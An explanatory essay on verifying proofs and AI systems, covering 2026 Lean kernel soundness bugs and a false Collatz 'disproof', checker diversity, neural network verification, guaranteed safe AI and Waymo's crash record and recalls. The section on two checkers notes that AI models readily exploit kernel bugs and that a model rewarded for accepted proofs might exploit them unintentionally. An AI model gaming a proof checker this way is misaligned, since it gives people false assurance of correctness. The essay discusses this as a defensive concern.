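### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026 a researcher working with Claude found seven bugs in the kernel of Rocq, the proof assistant behind CompCert.

On 22 July, Lean's developers released version 4.32.1 to fix a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release notes from Lean (2026), only a malicious program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit it. A Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and such programs could already fake a result in cruder ways. People who receive proofs from strangers are therefore supposed to use a tool called comparator, which the bug did not affect.

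Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. Lothar Collatz conjectured that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. For example, 6 leads to 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Nobody had proved or disproved the conjecture. Lean accepted Kumar's "disproof" and reported that it used no extra assumptions.

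The refutation was false. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan, who had also tested lean-zip, reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix an hour later, according to their postmortem, excerpted online by skybrian as *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. They acknowledge in the notes for Lean 4.32.2 that comparator offered no protection this time.

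The bug concerned data types nested inside other data types. A programmer can define a family tree, for example, as a person plus a list of smaller family trees, which nests the new type inside the existing type of lists. To check such a definition, the kernel builds a simplified copy of it. Some existing types take an extra argument that nothing inside them uses. The copy left out this argument, and the kernel never checked that the argument made sense. Kumar's proof used a nonsensical expression as the argument and derived a contradiction from it.

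Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, a vulnerability catalogue entry, lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected. The bug stayed hidden for so long partly because ordinary users could not trigger it. The part of Lean that translates what people type would have rejected the nonsensical expression, and only a program that sent its definition straight to the kernel could bypass that check.

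Lean 4.34.0, released on 14 September, fixed three more bugs that could let it accept a false theorem, and its notes give the causes. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported all three after using the company's internal models to search for bugs.

The first bug was in how the kernel checks whether two expressions are equal. The check sometimes fails to recognise a true equality, so it might confirm that A equals B and that B equals C, but not that A equals C. To save time, the kernel stored its successful results and combined them. It would therefore accept that A equals C if it had already confirmed the other two equalities, and reject it otherwise. A crafted input used this inconsistency to make the kernel build a rule that did not match its own type.

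The second bug involved Lean's restriction on extracting information from proofs. Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as interchangeable. Suppose one proof that an even number exists uses 2 as its example, and another uses 4. If someone could extract the examples, they could prove that 2 = 4, because the two proofs are interchangeable. The kernel forbids such extraction, but it did not apply the ban when it could not determine whether an object was a proof.

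The third bug was in Lean's runtime, which also contained the buffer overflow found in the lean-zip experiment. The runtime counts the references to each object so that it can reuse the object's memory when the count reaches zero. The 32-bit counter wrapped around after about 4.3 billion references. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could exploit this to make the kernel use memory that the runtime had already released.

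A fault elsewhere in the system can also make Lean display a false theorem as proved. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bogus proof that exploited a fault in a function for cutting pieces out of text. The security company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code, and stressed that the kernel's logic was not to blame. Lean 4.34.0 cannot be built with older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large numbers, because bugs in them could lead to unsound results.

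### How two checkers accepted the same false proof

Lean keeps whole proofs, so anyone can write another kernel and compare the results. The usual reason for doing so, given in Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, is that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to be present in another.

The best-known alternative is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Nanoda did not have the bug in Lean's kernel, but Kumar's false proof passed a week-old version of it because a separate bug let the same nonsensical expression through. Lean's kernel never examined the expression. Nanoda did, but failed to notice that the expression took a component from the wrong type of object. Jeremy Chen had already reported nanoda's bug, and the latest version no longer had it.

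Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed Lean's fix, suggested that both bugs were discovered in the same month because models had become strong enough to find them.

A second checker protects much better against accidents than against a deliberate search for exploits. If the bugs in two checkers are unrelated, a proof written in good faith will rarely trigger both. But someone who knows about both bugs and can combine them can write a proof that triggers both every time. An AI model whose training rewards it for getting proofs accepted might do this without anyone intending it. After the incident, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, said that "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels" (quoted in Brossard, 2026, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*).

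The second checker still makes an attack harder, because the attacker needs a usable bug in each program at the same time. Quick repairs shorten the period when both bugs are usable, and Lean's developers advised people who check untrusted proofs to update both checkers.

Checkers can also share a fault. Both nanoda and Lean's official kernel accepted the proof that exploited the extraction bug. Another checker, lean4lean, had the Collatz bug because its treatment of data types was copied from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation".

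The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests Lean checkers, has more evidence on shared faults. In late November 2026 it listed 36 entries, written in languages including Haskell, Fortran, COBOL and assembly, and ran them on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97. Nine entries accepted at least one, and six of them accepted the same one, which involved nested data types. If the nine had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, the chance of any six accepting the same invalid proof would have been below one in 90,000.

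That calculation makes the result look more surprising than it is, because some entries appear to be variants of one another and people often add a proof to the collection because a checker has already wrongly accepted it. Even so, at least four separately named projects contained the same mistake. Knight and Leveson's students had also made the same mistakes as one another in their missile programs. The difficulty of the task may explain both cases, since nested data types are a hard part of any Lean kernel.

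### The defence, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Lean's developers describe the Collatz bug as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in the logic the kernel is supposed to follow. Programmers can repair a missing check in an hour, but a contradiction in the logic would affect every correct kernel, and mathematicians might have to change the rules and redo some of their proofs.

The bugs also posed little danger to people checking their own work, because all three September bugs needed a deliberately constructed input, according to Lean's notes. They matter when a proof comes from an untrusted source. Each fixed bug can also be turned into a test for every other checker. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"* preserves the core of the Collatz exploit. Version 4.28.0 of the official kernel accepts it, while the current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean reject it.

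These defences faced a much larger case in November. On the 20th Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had worked with Claude, and the proof took 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody can read a proof of that length, and strong models had spent the summer finding ways to fool the checker. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore had to exclude a fake as well as an honest mistake. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics in Lean.)

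They announced the next day that the proof was correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that they used the official kernel and several other checkers written in different languages. They ran the checks on an export containing only the proof, so that no program hidden in the original files could interfere. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of the checks. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) says that all 175,187 modules passed and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Nanoda also accepted the full export.

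The reviewers also used two comparison tools to confirm that the theorem stated the Riemann hypothesis as Mathlib had already defined it, which no kernel can check by itself.

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Earlier, in *Lean4Lean* (2024), Mario Carneiro described writing the lean4lean checker in Lean itself and proving parts of it correct, which exposed one soundness bug. Those partial proofs did not protect lean4lean from the Collatz bug two years later. In the arena, con-leche and con-ron accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, though each declined to process three of them.

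A fake proof of the Riemann hypothesis would have had to get past all these programs, including two with correctness proofs, and then past the comparison of the statement. Shared faults make this more likely than the product of the programs' small failure probabilities, but it would still take a very unlikely combination of bugs.

### Who checks the checker

Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton were two of the three critics who attacked program verification in 1979. After the summer's bugs, they argued in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) that formal proof has only changed what people have to trust. Someone who accepts a Lean proof must also trust the kernel, the compiler that translated it, and the operating system it runs on. DeMillo and Lipton cite Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, which showed that a corrupted compiler can plant a flaw in the programs it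 compiles, including new versions of itself, and that reading the source code would never reveal the flaw.

They also fear that a false theorem could enter a shared library. Anyone whose work depends on that theorem could then prove any statement, because everything follows from a contradiction. They also object to the claim on Lean's home page that the kernel "guarantees absolute correctness".

They are right about the home page, since no kernel with a history of soundness bugs can support that promise. But they get one important detail of the Collatz case wrong when they blame nanoda's failure on "shared architectural blind spots", because the two checkers had different bugs. The extraction bug would have been a better example.

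Their main argument does not account for how much less people now have to check themselves. At Holzmann's best rate of one remaining defect per ten thousand lines, a hypothetical kernel of 5,000 lines would probably have none. At the same rate, 17 million lines of proof written by hand would contain 1,700 mistakes, any of which might invalidate the argument. Real kernels seem to do worse than this, since developers fixed four bugs in Lean's kernel in less than two months over the summer. But experts can read 5,000 lines many times, use AI models to search them for flaws and rewrite them in another language, which they cannot do with 17 million lines.

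Rewriting the kernel in different languages also weakens Thompson's objection. Kernels in Rust, Haskell and C++ normally go through different compilers, and the arena includes one written directly in assembly language. A corrupted compiler would have to insert matching flaws into several kernels, some of which it may never process.

Some trust always remains, because a proof that a checker is correct needs its own checker. The logic has the same limit. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system of rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so any proof that Lean's logic is consistent must assume something that Lean's logic cannot prove. Mathematicians accept such assumptions because they seem reasonable and decades of work have produced no contradiction. Paulson took a similar view of the software in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*,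 a response to the Collatz episode. Paulson wrote that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and that someone might find a terrible new one tomorrow.

Certifiers who accept formal proofs as evidence need a way to deal with bugs in the proof checker. As Brossard points out, if a manufacturer had used Lean to produce evidence for Common Criteria or DO-178C, the Collatz bug would have undermined that evidence until someone rechecked the proofs with a corrected kernel. Rechecking takes little time compared with repeating a test campaign. In the arena, the official kernel needs about 34 minutes of processor time to check all of Mathlib, and the fastest entry needs about one minute.

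The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which it still listed as unsolved on 22 November. The institute does not let any program make the final decision. A solution must appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it.

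## Neural networks: what a proof covers and what it leaves out

The proofs about seL4 and CompCert cover code that people wrote to do a particular job. The code that runs a neural network is mostly arithmetic and is much the same whether the network labels photographs or steers an aircraft. The networks differ in their *weights*, thousands or billions of numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Because no line of code states the rule a network follows, its developers cannot look it up when the network gives a wrong answer.

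A verifier can still prove things about a network, because the network's computations are arithmetic and follow exact laws. Deciding what to prove is harder. A car's camera software should recognise pedestrians, but nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixel brightness, especially one half hidden behind a van. The training examples are only a sample of what the developers want. In written software, people can correct a wrong specification once they notice the mistake, but nobody can write a complete specification for most tasks that neural networks do.

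### A collision-avoidance system

Specifications are easier to write when a network's inputs are physical measurements. The standard example is ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid other aircraft. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, they trained 45 small networks, totaling less than three megabytes, to imitate the table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested a new verifier on this early prototype.

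Each network covers one combination of the previous advice, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft are no longer safely separated in height, which has nine. Its five inputs are the distance ρ and direction θ to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading ψ relative to one's own, and the two speeds. The network scores five options: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

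One of the ten properties that Katz and colleagues checked is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and flying towards one's own. In symbols, with feet, radians and feet per second as the units:

1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_other ≥ 960
⟹ score(clear of conflict) > the lowest of the other four scores.

Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a proof covers all of the infinitely many situations in these ranges.

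The property is much weaker than "the aircraft will not collide". At these speeds, the aircraft approach each other at over 1,900 feet per second, so they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move one of them sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. The proof rules out absurd advice in this situation, but whether the aircraft miss each other depends on the networks' earlier advice.

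### How a verifier splits a network into cases

Each unit in the hidden layers of these networks multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and then applies a function called ReLU:

ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

A unit is *active* and outputs z if z is positive; it is *inactive* and outputs 0 if z is negative. If we knew which units were active, the whole network would reduce to a linear formula, and standard methods could quickly find its worst case.

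A tiny network with one input and two units shows how the verifier proceeds:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The task is to prove that y is never more than 1 when x is between 0 and 2. The verifier starts with rough bounds. The first unit's output is between 0 and 2 and the second's is between 0 and 1, so y must be between −1 and 2. This is too loose, because it ignores the fact that both units depend on the same x. But the bounds do show that the first unit's input is never negative, so the verifier can treat that unit as active. The second unit could be in either state, so the verifier splits the problem:

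- If the second unit is inactive, x is at most 1 and y = x, so y is at most 1.
- If it is active, x is at least 1 and y = x − (x − 1) = 1.

The property holds in both cases, which proves it for every x in the range.

A network with n such units could have up to 2^n cases. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, and 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Networks can encode a large family of logic puzzles that no known method always solves quickly, so any verifier will probably be too slow on some networks.

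Many networks are easier to verify than the worst case. After Reluplex split on about 10% of the units, the tighter bounds often determined the state of all the others. Reluplex proved the head-on property for all 42 applicable networks in just under eight hours. The full set of ten properties took about ten days, not counting five attempts that timed out.

Two properties were false. One required that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and it failed on 35 of 36 networks. The researchers concluded that the behaviour was acceptable and the property was at fault, because the networks were strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The other failure was a real disagreement between one network and the original table, which simulations had also shown. The plan was to retrain the network.

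Retraining changes the weights, so someone has to repeat every proof about the network. For ACAS Xu, this now takes little time. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of 13 tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems within the limit of 116 seconds each. They found 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. In 2017, Reluplex needed an average of 2.7 hours per network for the first property and failed to finish on four of the 45 networks. PyRAT, one of the 2026 tools, proved the same property for all 45 in under three seconds each.

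Verifiers can now handle some much larger networks, depending on how much the input may vary. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, solved all 18 problems about an image network with 138 million parameters, but in some of those problems only a single pixel could change. It solved 63% of 60 problems about smaller image networks, a set chosen to include many difficult problems.

### Certificates of robustness

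Tiny changes to an image, too small for a person to notice, can make a network change its answer. For image networks, researchers therefore usually try to prove *robustness*. A network is robust at an image x, within a distance ε, if every image that close gets the same label:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ⟹ label(x′) = label(x).

This avoids the need to define a pedestrian, because it requires only that nearly identical images get the same label.

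Even this modest property is hard to achieve. Ladner and colleagues report results for networks specially trained to be robust, tested on small photographs from ten classes. One network labelled 84% of the photographs correctly. The verifier could certify that 66% were labelled correctly and would keep the same label if each colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its range. For a similar network and changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57% and 35%.

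*Randomized smoothing* offers another route, which does not require the verifier to analyse the network's units at all. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times, run the network on each noisy copy, and take the most common label as the answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the most common label has probability p, the answer cannot change within a distance

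R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, because a normally distributed number has a 90% chance of being less than 1.28 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is therefore 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case. Moving the image by a distance r moves all its noisy copies with it. The most common label loses the most probability if the network's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move, in which case the label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). In the example, a move of 0.5 reduces it from 90% to 61%. At 0.64 it reaches 50%, and beyond that another label could become the most common.

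If colour values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 0.64 is enough to change one value in one pixel by more than half its range. But a typical colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and spreading the same distance evenly over them changes each by only 0.0017, less than half the smallest step between shades in an ordinary image file.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the certifier estimates it from a sample. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, then by the rule of three p is at least 0.997 with 95% confidence, which makes R about 1.37. The certificate therefore has a small chance of being wrong. With this method, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, for changes smaller than 0.5.

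A certificate of this kind covers the stability of an answer near one image, whether or not the answer is right. A network that labelled everything "cat" would be perfectly robust. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses randomized smoothing to certify wrong answers, by measuring how much a deliberately misleading image can change before the network might stop mislabelling it. A certificate for one photograph also does not cover other photographs, or snow on the lens, which could change the image by far more than R.

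### Rounding errors

Most proofs about networks assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 1) − 1,000 comes to 0, because 1,001 rounds to 1,000. The same calculation in a different order, (1,000 − 1,000) + 1, comes to 1. Networks commonly use 32-bit numbers, which keep about seven digits. The order in which a network's numbers are added can depend on the processor, the software library and how many images the computer processes at once.

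Rounding can make a valid proof misleading. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) examines a certifier that is formally proved correct and makes no rounding errors itself. The certifier still issued false certificates, guaranteeing that a network would give a single answer within some distance of an input when the network, running in 32-bit arithmetic, gave two. For three normally trained networks, the examples involved distances of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter, and a search at the distances people normally use found none.

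Murray got a different result by choosing weights that greatly magnified the rounding errors. One altered network still recognised 98% of handwritten digits correctly, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the usual distance, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a network that recognises small photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. As with Lean's kernel bugs, the danger is much greater when checking a stranger's work than when checking one's own.

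To solve this, Murray calculates a limit on the rounding error and requires a correspondingly larger margin before certifying an answer. The new certifier rejected all the false certificates from the experiments and takes milliseconds per image. Murray proved the underlying theory in Rocq, but the certifier itself is separate Python code without a proof.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, studied the same gap for a wider range of verifiers. They built networks that behaved differently in different computing environments, and every verifier they tried failed to detect this in at least two tests. Giving the verifier more precise arithmetic would not help, because the rounding happens when the deployed network runs. Szász and colleagues think a practical verifier would need strong assumptions about the deployment environment, such as a fixed order of operations.

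Another option is to verify the code that runs the network, including its rounding, with tools made for ordinary software. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), these tools work poorly on large networks, so practitioners either go back to assuming exact arithmetic or rely on tests instead of proof.

### Bugs in the verifiers

Neural network verifiers are themselves complicated programs, and their mistakes are hard to spot because usually nobody knows the right answer. VNN-COMP, a competition for these tools, accepts a proof as correct unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. Even by this lenient rule, eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a counterexample they had reported. The winner had one such result.

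The rule can also leave a disagreement unsettled. On 200 problems about image networks, a tool called ACT reported a proof for every one, while α,β-CROWN reported proofs for only 123. ACT may be better at this type of network, or it may have a bug. It received full credit because no tool found a counterexample, and the people who set the problems had already removed any with easily found counterexamples.

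In earlier years the judges allowed counterexamples to miss the stated limits by a tiny amount. Ladner and colleagues point out that, under that rule, one tool could get credit for proving a property and another for refuting the same property. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the limits exactly.

Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoided the problem by constructing test cases with known answers. One of their methods calculates exactly how far an image must move before its label can change. When they tested robustness within 99.9% of that distance, several verifiers wrongly reported counterexamples, an error the team attributes mainly to numerical tolerances. When they tested slightly beyond that distance, one popular verifier wrongly reported that the network was robust.

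The cause was a bug in how the verifier handled conditions joined by "or". Robustness problems contain many such conditions, because a network fails if the first wrong label scores higher than the correct one, or the second does, or the third. The verifier's developers have since fixed the bug.

Proof assistants use a small kernel to check the work of unreliable tools, and some neural network verifiers can similarly write out a proof for a separate checker. But verifiers often handle large networks by *abstraction*, reasoning about a simpler network that allows for everything the original could do. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Elboher, Isac and colleagues, 2025) notes that the proof-writing verifiers could not do this, and proposes a first way to combine abstraction with proof writing. The proofs can also become very large, and *Proof Minimization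 in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes how to remove steps the final argument does not need. VNN-COMP's organisers would like to require such proofs eventually.

### Guaranteed safe AI

To prove that an aircraft following ACAS Xu's advice will not collide, one would need a model of how both aircraft move as well as the networks. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want to extend this kind of reasoning to AI systems in general. Their proposal has three parts:

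- a *world model*, which describes how the system and its surroundings may behave
- a *safety specification*, which states what must or must not happen
- a *verifier*, which produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee could be a proof, but it could also be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

The main objection is that the uncertainty moves into the world model and the specification. In simplified form,

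P(harm) ≤ P(model or specification is wrong) + P(harm, if both are right).

Suppose a proof limits the chance of failure to one in a million if the model and the specification are right, but engineers are only 99% sure that they are. The overall limit is then about one in a hundred, and a stronger proof would hardly improve it. To reduce the remaining 1% doubt, the engineers would have to compare the model with the world, and that comparison has the same limits as testing.

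Dalrymple and colleagues partly address this in their proposal. The model of the world should include every effect that matters to the specification, in as much detail as the intended use demands, but it need not be complete. Where feasible, it should allow for more than can really happen, as a precaution. A model of a drone, for example, could allow any gust of wind up to 20 metres per second, and a proof based on it would cover all those gusts without anyone having to predict them. Engineers may also use a set of models, or a probability distribution over models, instead of a single one.

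This reply works well when engineers know what could vary and can measure its limits, as they often can for aircraft, but less well for a general-purpose assistant that advises millions of people. Nobody can list all the effects that matter or define harm precisely enough for a proof, which is one reason developers of large language models rely on tests and audits.

By 2026 researchers had put the three parts together for small machines. One set of problems in VNN-COMP 2026 combined controllers with descriptions of the machines they control. The tools had to prove that a machine starting in a safe state would stay safe, or find a counterexample. Three tools solved all 12 problems, half with proofs and half with counterexamples. Each machine's state consisted of only two to six numbers, such as a position or a speed.

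Another set of problems concerned the stability of a simplified drone that moves in two dimensions, and two tools solved all 80. A small neural network, trained to approximate the real equations, modeled the drone's motion. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation, and someone would have to show separately that it is close enough to a real drone.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) describes how to use results about a neural network in a larger proof about the machine it controls, with the aim of connecting the two more securely. For now, the proof assistant has to accept the neural network verifier's answer without checking it, so a bug like the one that Troxell and colleagues found could invalidate the whole proof.

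Models of less predictable surroundings are at an earlier stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still presents world models that systems can both learn and formally analyse as a vision for the next generation of AI agents. Yu's survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that accurate predictions are not enough to make a world model safe, because its errors can lead to unsafe decisions. The risk grows when a planner compares thousands of possible actions and picks the one with the best predicted result, because the model may well have overestimated that result.

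## Driverless cars: a measured safety record and repeated recalls

Nobody can specify the task of driving completely, so robotaxi companies justify their cars mainly by their low crash rates, and fix faults as they find them. The leading US company is Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent, Alphabet. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, has called the technology "not perfection" but safer than human drivers, as Baron reported in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*.

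### How many miles would be enough

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet could claim with 95% confidence to be no worse after n miles without a death, where

3/n = 1.09 × 10^−8, so that n ≈ 275 million.

This figure comes from *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance.

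It takes far more driving to show that the cars are better than people. Suppose their true death rate is 20% lower. Over 5 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 54 deaths and the cars about 43, a difference of 11. But a count that averages 43 varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √43 ≈ 6.6. For 95% confidence the difference must be at least 1.645 standard deviations, which is also about 11. Five billion miles are therefore only just enough, and through bad luck the cars would still fail the test half the time. In general, the distance needed is

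n = c × ((1.645 + z) / (h − c))²,

where h is the human rate, c is the cars' rate, and z depends on the risk of bad luck that the tester accepts. If z is 0, the cars fail half the time. If z is 0.842, they fail 20% of the time, and the distance rises to 11 billion miles.

Injuries and minor crashes are much more common than deaths, so measuring their rates takes fewer miles of driving. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's results at 95% confidence.

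| What the miles must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if none occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of passing | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

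### What Waymo's mileage can show

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is close to 275 million, but those miles include a fatal crash. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo's car may have done nothing wrong, but the human death rate also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault. One death in n miles raises the 95% upper limit on the death rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which for Waymo is 1.75 deaths per 100 million miles. The human rate is below that limit, so the mileage is not enough to show that the cars have a lower death rate than human drivers.

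Waymo publishes no separate comparison of deaths because its cars have driven too few miles. Instead, it cites simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but simulations of human crashes cannot reveal new kinds of crash that only a driverless car would have.

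The mileage is enough to compare injuries. Waymo's rates imply about 182 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 human drivers would have had over the same distance. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the counts are about 3 and 58, a reduction of 95%. Chance would rarely move a count of 182 by more than about 30, so it cannot explain the difference between 182 and 1,023.

The result therefore depends mainly on whether the human figure is right. Waymo builds it as follows:

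1. Take police records of crashes, and estimates of miles driven, from the counties where Waymo operates.
2. Keep only passenger vehicles on ordinary streets, leaving out freeways.
3. Give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most, since crowded areas have more crashes.
4. Add an allowance for injury crashes that nobody reported to the police, which federal researchers put at 32% of the total.

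The fourth step is the easiest to question, because the true share may differ between cities. Without it, the reduction would still be about 74%. The choice of location matters more. The human rate is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Waymo's rates are much closer, at 0.67 and 0.86, so the reductions are 90% and 65%.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' argument that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the result may mostly show that automatic emergency braking works. In an insurance study by Swiss Re and Waymo covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving recent models. Newer cars therefore explain little of the gap, though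 the study does not separate attentive drivers from distracted ones.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, independently studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles. It found that Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles serious enough to report to the police, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, but Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* cautions that this does not verify Waymo's figure for the full 271 million miles. The institute's president, David Harkey, said current data collection was not good enough to monitor a large expansion.

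Infobae also quotes Phil Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, who thinks that such totals can serve as publicity and make unusual cases seem less important. The recalls support this view, because most of the faults behind them injured nobody and so hardly affected the crash figures.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for school buses but then drove on while the lights were still flashing.

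Waymo explained the cause in a filing to the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' movements. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a waiting Waymo car as blocking the bus, so the car moved off to get out of the way.

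The fault was rare enough for ordinary test driving to miss, though the filing does not explain why Waymo's tests missed it. Police issued 12 citations for it in about seven weeks, while the fleet drove roughly 14 million miles. At that rate, test cars would have needed about 3.5 million miles of typical driving for a 95% chance of encountering at least one such case. The whole fleet drove that far in less than two weeks. Staged tests with a school bus could have revealed the fault much sooner, if they had included the right positions and movements.

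Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October, and the company had patched all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November. It formally recalled them in December.

Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses again after the repair. Police for the Austin school district gave Waymo a video from 1 December of a car passing a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute while children boarded, according to FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the repair had worked, because "a majority of incidents" came after it (quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March, as The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*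 reports.

One possible explanation is that several faults produced the same behaviour and the patch removed only one. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reports that Atlanta's schools counted six cases from May 2025 onwards. If the first was in May, it happened three months before the software release that Waymo blamed.

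### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025. Baron reports that Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director there, said at the time that construction and police activity can be different on freeways. Waymo therefore knew about both hazards before its cars had trouble with them.

In April 2026 six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a ramp and into construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving, made operational changes and then resumed it. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. With the second cause, as with the school buses, a rule meant to prevent one problem overrode a more important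 rule.

Waymo recalled 3,871 cars in June. New software improved the cars' recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority and slowed the cars when they might be in one. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

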